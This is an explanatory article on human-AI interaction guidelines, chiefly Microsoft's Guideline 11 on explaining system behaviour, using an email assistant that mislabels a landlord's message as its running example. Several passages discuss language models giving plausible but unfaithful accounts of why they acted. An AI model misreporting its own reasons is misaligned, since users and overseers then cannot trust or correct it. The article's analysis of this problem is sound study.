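# Human-AI interaction guidelines and the requirement that a system explain its actions

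## What does it mean for an AI system to explain itself?

A human-AI interaction guideline is a short published rule for how a product that uses artificial intelligence should behave towards its user. Since the 1990s, researchers and companies have written such rules for software that has to guess, such as mail filters, route planners, voice assistants and, more recently, products that run on language models. The best-known set is Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), which condenses more than 150 earlier recommendations into eighteen. Guideline 11 is "Make clear why the system did what it did", with the added detail that the user should have access to an explanation of why the system behaved that way.

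Whether an AI system can explain itself depends on what counts as an explanation and on how the system works inside. Some kinds of software store the reasons for their actions in a readable form, but language models do not.

### Guidelines, principles and laws

A guideline is specific enough that someone looking at the finished product can tell whether the designer followed it. Amershi and colleagues therefore required each rule to state an action in about three to ten words, start with a verb and contain no conjunction, so that an evaluator would judge one thing at a time. They dropped "build trust" from their list because it was too vague to design for.

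An ethical principle, such as "build trust", names a value and leaves the means open. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* calls on those who build and run AI systems to give people plain information about the factors and logic behind an output, "where feasible and useful". A company could accept this principle and still not know what to show users. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had issued such statements, and objected that AI development lacked both proven methods for turning principles into practice and strong legal and professional accountability. Guidelines provide some of the missing methods but no accountability, since no one can take a company to court for ignoring Guideline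 11.

A law differs from both because a court or regulator can enforce it. The OECD principle is not a law. *OECD updates AI principles* (2024), a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the recommendation containing the principle as non-binding, though it carries a political commitment from the countries that adhere to it.

### Why AI products needed rules of their own

Older usability advice assumes that a program behaves the same way each time and that careful design can prevent most errors. These assumptions are fair for conventional machines. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (2021) contrasts these machines, which behave as their designers expect, with AI systems, which can produce biased and unexpected results.

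A mail filter has no direct measure of whether a message matters to its reader, so it estimates the probability from indirect signs and is sometimes wrong. Priority Inbox, a Gmail feature that Google launched in 2010, ranked mail by the probability that the user would act on it within a set time. Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater reported in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* that it was about 80 per cent accurate, measured against users' later behaviour. They thought the real figure was higher, because people open plenty of mail they would call unimportant. But even at 90 per cent, someone who receives fifty messages a day would have five misclassified.

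AI can also make software less consistent. Amershi and colleagues give the examples of a phone keyboard that suggests different words for the same text after an update, and a search engine that returns different results to different people. They also describe a problem specific to software that filters information for users, whose mistakes hide information. A user can ignore a bad film recommendation but won't see a message that the filter has wrongly hidden.

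### A message from the landlord

Suppose a tenant uses an email assistant that runs on a language model. The company that sells the assistant, its operator, places instructions ahead of everything else the model receives, and the tenant cannot see them. On Monday the landlord writes that a plumber needs access to the flat on Thursday. The assistant files the message as unimportant. The tenant finds it on Friday and asks the assistant why.

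Suppose that three things could have produced the label:

- the sender's address, which is a no-reply address at a letting agency;
- a line in the operator's hidden instructions, which tells the model to give automated notices low priority;
- the wording of the message, which opens with "Dear resident" and reads like a circular.

Microsoft's support page *Prioritize my inbox* describes how Copilot, an assistant in the Outlook mail program, ranks incoming mail as high, normal or low priority. Copilot bases the ranking on the people in the thread, their job titles, the content of the message and other factors. It starts with a set of rules, and users can add their own in ordinary English, such as "It's from my manager". When a user selects a message, a few lines appear explaining why it is important.

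### Cause, justification and description

The tenant might get any of three replies, and everyday English would call each of them an explanation.

An email assistant might explain the label it gave a message in three ways. "The message came from a no-reply address" gives a cause, and is true as an explanation only if that fact led the software to apply this label. "Circulars to residents rarely need an answer" is a justification. It gives a reason why the label was sensible, and the reason may be a good one even if it played no part in what the software did. "The assistant looks at the sender, the content and your preferences" describes how the system works in general, and would be just as true if the message had landed at the top of the inbox.

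Causes and justifications are the easiest to mix up, since both can follow the word "because". *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu, who warns against confusing an accurate description of how a model reached its decision with a correct argument for the right answer. The philosopher David Chalmers also separates the two. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* summarises his proposal for recording what goes on in an AI system, in which one kind of log would hold the justifications for the system's attitudes and another would hold the internal mechanisms that caused them. Products make the distinction less carefully. Microsoft presents the lines in Outlook as "explanation and reasoning", while the description of a screenshot on the same page refers to a "justification message". A user who reads those lines cannot tell whether they give causes or justifications.

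Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, and a global explanation describes how the system works in general. Gmail has had both. In late 2010, Takacsi-Nagy (2010) wrote in *A Priority Inbox update* that users wanted to know why Gmail had classed certain messages as important, and that hovering over the marker would now show a short local explanation, such as "Important mainly because of the people in the conversation." Google's help page *Importance markers in Gmail* gives a global explanation. It lists signals that the feature uses for everyone, including whom the user writes to and how often, which messages the user opens, and keywords in the mail the user tends to read, but it leaves a good deal out. When Amershi and colleagues asked design practitioners to try their guidelines on existing products, one tester of an email filter found a list of the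 things that affected its decisions but was not satisfied, and asked, "Do each of these affect it equally?" The tenant would have the same question about a list that contained the sender, the wording and the instructions.

### Plausible and faithful

The remaining two terms, plausible and faithful, matter most for language models. A plausible explanation convinces a reader, whether or not it is true of the system. A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of the output. An explanation can be either one without the other. If the no-reply address alone produced the label, then "it read like a circular" is plausible but unfaithful. If the label depended on a quirk of the address, such as a hyphen in the agency's name, the tenant would probably refuse to believe the faithful explanation.

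Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it is dangerous to confuse a plausible explanation, which people find convincing, with a faithful one, which reflects the model's actual reasoning. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, and the judge takes it for the program's actual reasoning, that may be the worst case. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Asking users to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility.

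Checking whether people make better decisions with an explanation also doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful to how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of its input as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights were wholly unfaithful.

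On their account, faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what the system computed, so one can always find some input on which it misleads. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model and task than whether it is faithful at all. The tenant does not need the whole computation, and one sentence would be enough if it correctly named what led to the system's decision.

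### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token can be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. To write an answer, the software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The choice of token usually involves some chance, so the same message can get different labels on different occasions.

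A model's context is the text it receives. For the tenant's assistant, the context holds the operator's instructions, the tenant's preferences, the landlord's message with its sender line, and whatever the model has written so far. Markers separate these parts, but the model processes all the parts in the same calculation.

That calculation involves two sets of numbers. The weights, which number in the billions in a large model, are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the product. The network computes the activations from the weights and the current context, so they differ from message to message. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers. Each layer transforms these lists and mixes information between them, so the numbers for "resident" come to reflect the "Dear" before it and perhaps the instruction further up. The last layer gives a score to every token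 that could come next, and the assistant writes "unimportant" because that word scored well.

Many models now write out some working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text joins the context, so the answer can depend on it, but the answer can also depend directly on everything else in the context. When a model labels a tenant's message, for example, its chain of thought might discuss the greeting at length even though the address determines the label. If the tenant asks why, the model generates its reply the same way it generated the label, one token at a time, from a context that now includes the question. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the reply matches the computation behind the label, so researchers have had to devise experiments to find out how often it does.

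### Why there is no rule to read back

Earlier systems could answer the tenant's question more directly. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, used rules that people had written, and it could list those that had contributed to a diagnosis.

Priority Inbox had no such rules, but its arithmetic was open to view. Aberdeen and colleagues describe several hundred features of a message, each expressed as a number $f_i$, such as the share of the sender's mail that the recipient reads. Each feature has a weight $g_i$ common to all users and a personal correction $w_i$. The system multiplies, adds everything up into a score $s$, and turns the score into a probability $p$:

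$$s = \sum_i f_i g_i + \sum_i f_i w_i, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

A few features exist only in the personal part. If $s$ clears a threshold set for that user, the message counts as important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for the landlord's message the sender's record contributes −2.0, a word in the subject line +0.5 and the history of the thread +0.3. The score is −1.2 and the probability about 23 per cent. Without the sender's contribution, the score would be +0.8 and the probability about 69 per cent. If the threshold is zero, the sender's record kept the message from counting as important, and a note giving that as the reason would be faithful. Anyone with the numbers could work this out by subtraction.

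Such subtraction is not possible with a language model, because its weights do not belong to named features like "share of this sender's mail that the recipient reads". Nor did its developers choose the weights one by one. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) likewise says that models learn their own strategies in training, and that these are inscrutable to the people who build them. Looking directly at the activations does not explain the model's behaviour either, because single units in the network respond in patterns that match no human concept. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tries to reduce this difficulty. The research field of interpretability nevertheless tries to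 explain a model's behaviour from its activations and weights.

The operator's hidden instruction is a partial exception, because somebody wrote it and the assistant could quote it if the operator allowed. But the instruction only covers what to do with automated notices. Nobody wrote down how the model should decide whether a landlord's message is one.

### What a true answer would pick out

A true answer would tell the tenant which of the three possible causes determined the output. The natural check is a counterfactual test, in which someone changes one part of the input, reruns the system and sees whether the output changes. If the same message sent from the landlord's personal address is classified as important, the original address was a cause.

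The causes may be hard to separate. The hidden line may have affected the label only because "Dear resident" made the message look automated. Removing either the line or the greeting would then change the label, and an explanation that mentioned only one would be incomplete. Or the address and the wording might each have been enough to produce the label. Changing either one alone would then leave the label the same, and a hasty tester would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. A single rerun also proves little, because the system chooses tokens partly at random. A cause may change only how often the label appears, for example from two runs in ten to nine.

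The tenant needs the right explanation because each cause calls for a different remedy. If the letter went unread because of the sender's address, the landlord can write from another one. If the wording was the cause, a more personal message will get through. If the operator's instruction was enough by itself, neither change will help, and the tenant has to add a preference that overrides it or complain to the company. If the assistant wrongly cites the wording in that case, the tenant will ask the landlord for friendlier letters, and the next one will also go unread.

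## Where did the guidelines come from, and how were they tested?

Designers were discussing the tenant's problem decades before email assistants ran on language models. In *How Might People Interact with Agents*, Norman (1994) asked how people would feel when automatic systems chose the articles they read, ranked their daily mail and answered some of it for them. He was writing about agents, programs that act on a person's behalf without step-by-step instructions, for example by reserving a hotel room or setting up a meeting. Agents were simple then, but Norman expected more capable ones and thought the main difficulties would be social, not technical.

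Norman argued that people would accept agents only if they felt in control. They had to be able to find out what an agent had done for them, trust it to ask before doing anything expensive, and trace its actions and undo the ones they objected to. He also wanted designers to give users a conceptual model, a simple and accurate picture of what the agent does and how. He compared the record of an agent's actions to a bank statement, which many people like to check every month even though they seldom find an error. He expected users to want less reporting once they trusted an agent, so he proposed letting them reduce the reports while keeping the full record available.

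Such a record would show the tenant that the assistant filed the landlord's message as unimportant on Monday, and the tenant could reverse that, but it would not explain why the assistant did it. The conceptual model comes closer to explaining why, but it amounts to a global explanation, and the tenant needs a local one. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide all of this.

Norman also worried that people would expect too much. If a program recognises spoken words, people assume that it understands language, and a human face on the screen encourages the same mistake. He saw no moral problem with human-like characters as long as nobody was deceived, but he advised companies to offer an alternative to users who did not want them. Höök's *Steps to take before intelligent user interfaces become real* (2000) follows the same line of thought. Amershi and colleagues credit both writers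 with the advice to keep expectations realistic and to build in safeguards, such as asking the user to confirm an action or limiting how much the software does alone.

### The Office Assistant and the cost of interrupting

Many people first met an agent of this kind in Microsoft Office. From 1997 it included the Office Assistant, an animated character, by default a paperclip, that watched what users did and offered help. The Assistant became notorious for interrupting people who seemed to be starting a letter. Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001 and later removed it. The idea came partly from Lumière, a Microsoft research project that used people's recent actions, the state of the program and the words of their questions to estimate what they were trying to do. The released Assistant used simpler rules to decide when to appear.

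In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, one of the Lumière researchers, discussed the wider dispute about such helpers. He described one group of researchers who wanted to build agents and another who thought the effort better spent on direct manipulation, in which users do things themselves by clicking and dragging. Horvitz wanted to combine the two, so that either the person or the program could take the next step. He blamed the failings of existing agents on poor guesses about what users wanted, bad timing, too little thought about costs and benefits, and too few ways for users to start a service or repair its results. Users of the paperclip had made much the same complaints, though Horvitz did not mention it.

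Horvitz's twelve principles address these failings. Automation should offer more value than doing the job by hand. The program should allow for its uncertainty about the user's goals, choose a suitable time to act, weigh the benefits of acting against the drawbacks, and ask the user when it is unsure. Users should find it easy to start and stop the service, wrong guesses should do little harm, and the program should do less when it is less certain. It should also let users refine its results, behave politely, remember recent exchanges and keep learning.

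He illustrated the principles with LookOut, a prototype that added automatic scheduling to the Outlook mail program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. It had been trained on about a thousand messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to check. If it could not work out the day, it opened the calendar at the most likely week.

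The choice between acting and waiting follows a rule from decision theory. Let $p$ be the probability that the user has the goal $G$, here using the calendar. Each combination of what the program does and what the user wants has a value $u$ between 0 and 1. The expected values of acting ($A$) and of not acting ($\neg A$) are then

$$eu(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$eu(\neg A) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

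The program should act when the first number is larger. Setting the two equal gives the threshold probability $p^*$ above which acting is better:

$$p^* = \frac{c}{b+c}$$

Here $b = u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)$ is what the user gains if the program acts when help is wanted, and $c = u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)$ is what the user loses if it acts when help is not wanted. Some invented values show how this works, including the option of asking first:

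| | User wants the calendar | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Ask first | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Do nothing | 0.40 | 0.90 |

If the program cannot ask the user, $b$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.4, so it should open the calendar whenever $p$ is above 40 per cent. If the user is deep in other work and an unwanted calendar is worth 0 instead of 0.5, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. If the program can ask and the original values apply, it should do nothing when $p$ is below 25 per cent, ask when $p$ is between 25 and about 63 per cent, and open the calendar when $p$ is higher. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly.

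The rule would have made the tenant's assistant more careful. If hiding a notice the tenant needs does nine times as much harm as hiding a circular does good, the assistant should be at least 90 per cent sure that something is a circular before hiding it.

None of the twelve principles requires a program to give its reasons. When users held the cursor over LookOut's icon, they saw a summary of what the program intended to do, but not why. The program had both the probability and the threshold, so a designer could have shown them to users, but Horvitz was mainly concerned with when a program should act and how a user could step in.

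### From 168 recommendations to eighteen guidelines

Twenty years later, Horvitz was one of the thirteen researchers behind the Microsoft guidelines. By then there was plenty of advice, but designers had trouble finding it because researchers published it in many venues, often only in passing at the end of a paper about something else. It was also unclear whether advice for one kind of product held for another.

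Amershi and colleagues gathered recommendations from three places:

- guidelines from inside and outside Microsoft, which they grouped into themes and compared with a sample of AI products and with customers' reviews and bug reports;
- recent articles and editorials for the public;
- scholarly papers on AI design.

This gave them 168 possible guidelines. They do not claim that the list is complete, because many suggestions in the literature are not labeled in a way that a search would find.

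Three members of the team grouped related ideas among the 168 into 35 concepts. They then dropped 15 that were too vague, applied to only one kind of product ("establish that the bot is not human"), or weren't specific to AI ("display output effectively"). The remaining 20 became the first draft.

Eleven team members tested the draft guidelines with an adapted heuristic evaluation, a usability test in which evaluators check an interface against a list of rules and note where it breaks them. Because they were testing the guidelines themselves, they also noted where a product followed each guideline and whether the guideline made sense. Each evaluator spent an hour on products of their own choice. Together they covered thirteen products or features, including two email filters and a navigation system.

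The team then merged overlapping rules. The rules about telling users when to take control and handing over to a human where appropriate both became part of the rule about doing less when in doubt. The team also dropped two rules for which nobody could find an example and split others to meet their ban on conjunctions, ending up with eighteen guidelines. For instance, "Allow efficient invocation, correction, and dismissal" became three guidelines.

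### The eighteen guidelines

The guidelines fall into four groups according to when they are likely to matter. The first two concern what a user learns at the start:

1. Make clear what the system can do.
2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do. Users should know how often to expect mistakes. One music app hinted at this with the phrase "we think you'll like".

Four apply during normal use:

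3. Time services based on context. The system should take account of what the user is doing before it acts or interrupts.
4. Show contextually relevant information. A search for a film title might bring up today's showings nearby.
5. Match relevant social norms. This covers matters such as how formally a voice assistant speaks.
6. Mitigate social biases. The system should not reinforce unfair stereotypes.

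Five are for when the system gets something wrong:

7. Support efficient invocation. Users should be able to call up the service easily when they need it.
8. Support efficient dismissal. They should be able to close or ignore it just as easily.
9. Support efficient correction.
10. Scope services when in doubt. An unsure system should ask or do less. A phone keyboard can offer three or four words instead of completing the text itself.
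11. Make clear why the system did what it did.

The last seven concern use over a longer period:

12. Remember recent interactions. Someone who has just searched for an actor can then ask "who is he married to".
13. Learn from user behavior.
14. Update and adapt cautiously. Changes should not disrupt what the user is doing.
15. Encourage granular feedback. Users can react to a single output, for example by marking one email as important.
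16. Convey the consequences of user actions. A social network might tell users that hiding an advertisement will affect which ones they see later.
17. Provide global controls. These are settings for what the system monitors and how it behaves in general.
18. Notify users about changes.

Amershi and colleagues say that eight of the eighteen guidelines correspond to principles in Horvitz's paper. From a comparison of the two lists, these appear to be Guidelines 3, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 13, which deal with timing, manners, starting and stopping a service, correcting it, limiting it when in doubt, memory and learning. Guideline 11 has no counterpart among Horvitz's twelve principles. Its closest forerunners are Norman's conceptual model and a large body of later research on explaining what AI systems do.

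### What 49 practitioners found

For the main test, Amershi and colleagues recruited 49 practitioners from outside their team, mostly researchers, designers and interns, with at least a year's experience of working in or studying human-computer interaction. The team chose twenty popular products, two in each of ten categories such as email, navigation and voice assistants. Two of the twenty came from Microsoft. Each participant had a week to examine one feature of a familiar product, which the team expected to take about an hour.

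For each guideline, participants decided whether it applied to the feature. If it did, they looked for examples of the product following or breaking it and rated each example on a five-point scale from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied". At the end, they rated how clear each guideline was.

The team counted 785 responses after cleaning the data:

| Response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Product follows the guideline | 313 | 40% |
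| Product breaks the guideline | 277 | 35% |
| Neutral | 89 | 11% |
| Guideline does not apply | 106 | 14% |

Practitioners could therefore usually find some part of a product to which a guideline applied. Guidelines 1, 4 and 12 were relevant and widely followed, while Guidelines 2, 11 and 17 were relevant but often broken. Guidelines 3, 5 and 6 drew the most "does not apply" responses. Participants disagreed about bias in particular. One thought a navigation app could not be biased, while another objected that its walking times assumed a healthy user.

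The data cleaning made the guidelines look somewhat easier to apply than they were. The team removed 73 "does not apply" responses from evaluators who meant only that they could not find an example, and counted another 20 as violations. This reduced the number of such responses from about 200 to 106. The team had a good reason for removing the 73, since a guideline can be relevant even if an evaluator finds no example of it. But evaluators are supposed to use these guidelines to inspect products, and their difficulty finding examples suggests that some guidelines were hard to check.

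Amershi and colleagues also state that participants found at least one case of every guideline being followed or broken in every product category, but they report no cases of Guideline 10 in social networks or of Guideline 14 in activity trackers. Some participants said they could not judge these guidelines in one session or without knowing how the software worked. Payment may also have affected the totals, because participants received a gift card worth at least $50, and up to $70 if they supplied screenshots of examples.

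The study also tested whether people could tell the guidelines apart. Participants mistook one guideline for another in 56 cases. They confused the original versions of Guidelines 12 and 13, "Maintain working memory" and "Learn from user behavior", seven times, apparently because "memory" suggested something that builds up over months. The team reworded nine guidelines and showed the old and new versions to eleven more experts. Most preferred the new wording for every guideline except 15, where the team kept the revision because it was easier to distinguish from Guideline 17. Ten of the eleven agreed that Guidelines 1 and 2 meant different things, though five still found them hard to distinguish.

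These results support only the claim that people trained in usability can understand the guidelines, mostly tell them apart and find examples of them in ordinary products. Nobody measured whether products that follow the guidelines have fewer errors, happier users or better decisions. The 277 violations came from popular products, so a product can evidently break a guideline and still succeed.

### Who took part and what the list leaves out

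All the outside participants came through one company. Amershi and colleagues recruited the 49 practitioners from internal mailing lists at "a large software company", evidently Microsoft, and found the eleven experts there through personal referrals. They defend this sample by saying that eleven of the 49 practitioners were interns from universities around the world, that they selected people mainly for their experience with usability methods, and that few participants could have received all their training inside the company. They also think company values would hardly affect how people rate a sentence's clarity.

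That is a fair answer about the clarity ratings, but it does less to show that the list covers the right things. Although participants could add comments, their task was to apply eighteen rules that a Microsoft team had already chosen, so the study was not a good way to find a rule that everyone at the company had overlooked.

The team deliberately left out rules about the underlying model because they wanted rules that an evaluator could check by looking at an interface. One omitted rule was Horvitz's principle that a program should weigh costs, benefits and uncertainties before acting. Another was that designers should be "especially conservative in the beginning", and a third concerned how often a system should try something new instead of repeating what has worked. The team considered these rules important but hard to see in a finished product. They also expected that voice assistants,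 surgical robots and partly self-driving cars would need further rules. They said that a system could follow the guidelines on social norms and bias and still harm people's livelihoods.

Because of the focus on interfaces, an evaluator applying Guideline 11 can check that the tenant's assistant offers a clear explanation, but not that the explanation is faithful. An unfaithful explanation could therefore pass the inspection.

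### Do users prefer products that follow the guidelines?

Microsoft now presents the guidelines of Amershi and colleagues as "evidence-based best practices", with a library of examples and a workbook to help teams decide which ones to prioritise. The 2019 study could not show how much users would care about any one guideline. Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*. Amershi and Vorvoreanu worked on both studies, so the second was not an independent check. Li and colleagues also took it as established that the guidelines work, and asked how each affects people's preferences and feelings.

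Li and colleagues used factorial surveys because building two versions of a real AI product for every guideline would have been expensive. In a factorial survey, participants read short descriptions of a situation, called vignettes, in which researchers systematically vary one or more details. The team ran a separate experiment for each of the eighteen guidelines, using fictional office software such as document editors and email programs. They avoided music recommenders because the stakes seemed too low for people to notice a difference, and they avoided medical systems and self-driving cars because experts should judge those.

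In the experiment on Guideline 1, both vignettes described a slide program with a feature that coaches people as they practise a talk. In the version that followed the guideline, users were told that the feature would comment on their speed, filler words and any inappropriate language. In the version that broke the guideline, they were told only that it would help them improve their presentation style. Every participant read both versions, in random order.

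The researchers also varied how well the product worked. All participants read that it sometimes made mistakes, but half read that it "most of the time worked well" and half that it "sometimes worked well". After each vignette, participants answered thirteen questions on seven-point scales about their feelings (such as whether they would feel in control), the product's quality and their trust in the product. They then saw the two versions side by side, described the difference, chose one and explained their choice.

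The sample came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of 1,300 responses, 145 belonged to two experiments that the researchers had to discard, and 112 of the rest came from people who failed an attention check. This left 1,043 people, or about 65 for each of the sixteen remaining experiments.

The two discarded experiments concerned Guideline 2, on telling users how often a system makes mistakes, and Guideline 16, on telling them how their actions will affect it later. Both failed the manipulation check, which tests whether participants noticed the difference the researchers meant to create. If participants cannot tell which product states its error rate more clearly, we can't use their preferences to judge the value of stating it. The study therefore has no results for either guideline.

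In almost all the other experiments, participants preferred the product that followed the guideline and generally rated it higher. They said that such products gave them more control, seemed more reliable or made them feel more productive. Some chose the product that broke the guideline, most often because of worries about privacy and trust or as a matter of taste.

Li and colleagues wondered whether following a guideline might make up for a product that works less well. In most experiments, they found no sign that a guideline's effect depended on performance. This is weak evidence against such a dependence, because the two performance conditions differed by only a few words and each had about 32 readers.

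The experiment on Guideline 11 passed its manipulation check, so participants noticed whether the product explained itself. But this kind of experiment can only measure how people react to the description of an explanation. The product was fictional and no model had produced any output, so the faithfulness of the explanation could not be assessed. Participants also had no decision to make using the explanation. The researchers point to a separate literature on how and when explanations are effective.

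Other limits apply to all sixteen experiments. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which attitudes measured with vignettes did predict behaviour, but someone who likes a feature when reading about it may still find it tiresome in regular use. The participants also viewed AI more favourably than the American public did, and about 82 per cent supported its development. Because each experiment used its own product and vignettes, the researchers warn against comparing results across guidelines. A company therefore cannot use the study to decide whether to spend money on explanations (Guideline 11) or on easier correction (Guideline 9).

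### Differences between users

An average can hide the fact that a design suits some people better than others. Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans*, went back to the same sixteen experiments to look for such differences. They used data from 1,016 participants who had also completed a questionnaire about how they approach problems with technology. It comes from GenderMag, a method for finding features that cause more trouble for some groups of users than for others. The questionnaire has 36 questions and places each person on five scales:

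- how willing they are to take risks with technology;
- how confident they are with computers;
- whether they use technology to get a task done or because they enjoy it;
- whether they gather information thoroughly or selectively before acting;
- whether they learn by following a process or by tinkering.

The researchers expected people who avoid risk to react differently from people who accept it, and similar differences on the other four scales. They report 112 patterns, spread across all five scales, that the combined results had hidden. Problem-solving style also helped explain differences between genders, and between combinations of gender and age.

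The figure of 112 should be read with some caution, because five scales and sixteen experiments give eighty chances to find a difference, before counting the separate questions about feelings, trust and quality. The patterns are best treated as hypotheses for designers to test on their own products, especially since the participants were reading about imaginary software.

Even so, the scales suggest why one explanation may not suit everyone. A tenant who likes to gather all the facts might want to see every factor that affected where the landlord's message went, while another might want only a one-line explanation and a button to move the message back to the inbox.

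## What does Guideline 11 ask for?

Guideline 11 would allow either kind of explanation. Its heading is "Make clear why the system did what it did", and a one-sentence description adds that users should be able to "access an explanation of why the AI system behaved as it did". The text does not specify how long the explanation should be, what it should contain or who should write it.

Guideline 11 is worded in the past tense, and Amershi and colleagues say it is about why something happened, "after the fact". The word "access" means that the system doesn't have to show the explanation until the user wants it. A mail program could show its reasons under every message or only when the user clicks a button. One tester in the 2019 study gave a shopping site credit for a "Why recommended" link that users had to click.

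The heading sets a stricter standard than the description. "Make clear" suggests that the user will understand the explanation, while "access an explanation" only requires that one be available. A page of statistics behind a link might meet the description and still leave the tenant confused. The testers tended to apply the stricter standard, and counted it as a violation when they could find an explanation but couldn't understand it.

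Amershi and colleagues placed Guideline 11 in the group "when wrong", alongside the guidelines on dismissing and correcting a service. This fits the tenant's case, since the tenant asks for a reason only because the plumber's visit went unnoticed. But a system usually can't detect which of its outputs are mistakes, so every label needs an explanation. In most of the testers' examples of the guideline being applied, nothing had gone wrong. One example was a navigation app's note that it had picked the fastest route.

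The guideline also refers to the system, which includes more than the model. The tenant's assistant includes the operator's hidden instructions, so an explanation that covered only the landlord's message could leave out something that affected the label.

### Why the wording changed

The 49 practitioners worked with an earlier version of Guideline 11, "Make explanations of behavior available". Eight responses confused it with Guideline 1, which then read "Make capabilities clear". The two were easy to confuse because "explanations of behavior" could mean a general account of how a product behaves, which is close to an account of what it can do. The team rewrote Guidelines 1, 2 and 11 in parallel language to bring out the differences. All eleven experts who checked the new versions agreed that Guidelines 1 and 11 meant different things, although three still found them hard to distinguish.

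Guidelines 1 and 11 still overlap. One tester said that an activity tracker followed Guideline 1 because it listed what it measured and explained how. Another said that a different tracker broke Guideline 11 because it did not explain how it counted steps. Both testers were looking for the same kind of global explanation. Microsoft now encourages designers to use one explanation for both purposes. Its *Pattern 1B* recommends the Guideline 11 techniques as a way to show users what a system can do.

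### Does the explanation have to be true?

Guideline 11 does not state that an explanation must be faithful. The word "why" can reasonably be read as requiring the real cause, since a false account of why the assistant hid the landlord's message does not explain why it did so. But an evaluator cannot check whether an explanation meets that requirement by looking at an interface.

The testers in the 2019 study could not check whether an explanation gave the system's real reason. The one who praised the navigation app saw only the words "Fastest Route". Another thought that a music service followed the guideline because its recommendations came with notes such as "from the same artist". Such a note may be true even if the service recommended the song for another reason, such as its popularity that week.

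If one email assistant wrongly gave the greeting as the reason for its action, and another truthfully gave a hyphen in the agency's address, an evaluator would probably pass the first and might fail the second for being unclear. A company that wants to do well in such an inspection has a reason to make its explanations plausible, but gains nothing by making them faithful.

The HAX Toolkit, Microsoft's website for teams applying the guidelines, partly fills this gap. Its *Pattern 11B*, which covers global explanations, lists inaccurate explanations as a common pitfall and suggests asking an expert to check that the explanation is "sufficiently accurate". *Pattern 11A* (2021), which covers local explanations, tells designers to find out how the system made the decision, but does not list inaccuracy as a pitfall. The warning would be most useful in *Pattern 11A*, because the tenant needs a local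 explanation.

Elsewhere the toolkit counts a justification as an explanation. Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations* describes evidence that helps people check whether an AI system's answer is correct, and treats this as a way to meet Guideline 11. Such evidence can be more useful than an account of what caused the answer. If an assistant summarises a lease and quotes the relevant clause, the tenant can check the summary against it. But the clause doesn't explain how the model produced the summary, because the tenant could check it equally well if the model had guessed.

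### What testers found in real products

The practitioners reported more violations of Guideline 11 than of most other guidelines and rarely judged it irrelevant to the product they were testing. Amershi and colleagues conclude that people could imagine uses for an explanation but often could not get one, even though researchers had worked on the subject for years.

Some products offered no explanation. A tester of a shopping site wrote, "I have no idea why this is being shown to me", and wondered whether the site was trying to sell things nobody needed. A tester of a music service opened a recommended song's details and found no reason for the recommendation. A tester of an email filter had almost exactly the tenant's problem. The tester couldn't tell whether the filter had classed a message as unimportant because of its content, its sender or something else, and could find neither a reason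 for the individual message nor a summary of the rules the filter had learned.

Other products gave explanations that testers found inadequate. One navigation app always called its suggestion the "best route" without giving the criteria. The app that wrote "Fastest Route" passed with an equally short explanation because "fastest" names a criterion. An email filter listed the factors it used but not their importance, and one tester asked whether they all counted equally.

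These results show that explanations were scarce, but are weaker evidence that users miss having them, because the testers were usability specialists whose task was to look for explanations. Amershi and colleagues also cite earlier research by Bunt, Lount and Lauzon suggesting that explanations may matter less where mistakes have minor consequences, as in music recommendation, than in medicine or finance.

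### When a designer should hold back

Amershi and colleagues accept that a company may have financial or business reasons not to explain. They give the example of web search, where website owners could use explanations of the rankings to push their pages up the list without making them more useful. An email filter has the same problem. A tenant who learns that the phrase "Dear resident" lowered a message's rank can ask the landlord to drop it, but a sender of junk mail can open an account, read the same explanation and drop the phrase too.

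Guideline 11 makes no exception for such cases. Microsoft's *Guideline 11*, the toolkit's page on the rule, adds that designers should provide explanations "as appropriate" and use them judiciously, because the mere presence of an explanation has been shown to make users trust a system more. Microsoft warns that this can lead to over-reliance, in which people accept the system's output even when it is wrong. The page also notes that the content and design of an explanation affect whether it helps people or distracts them.

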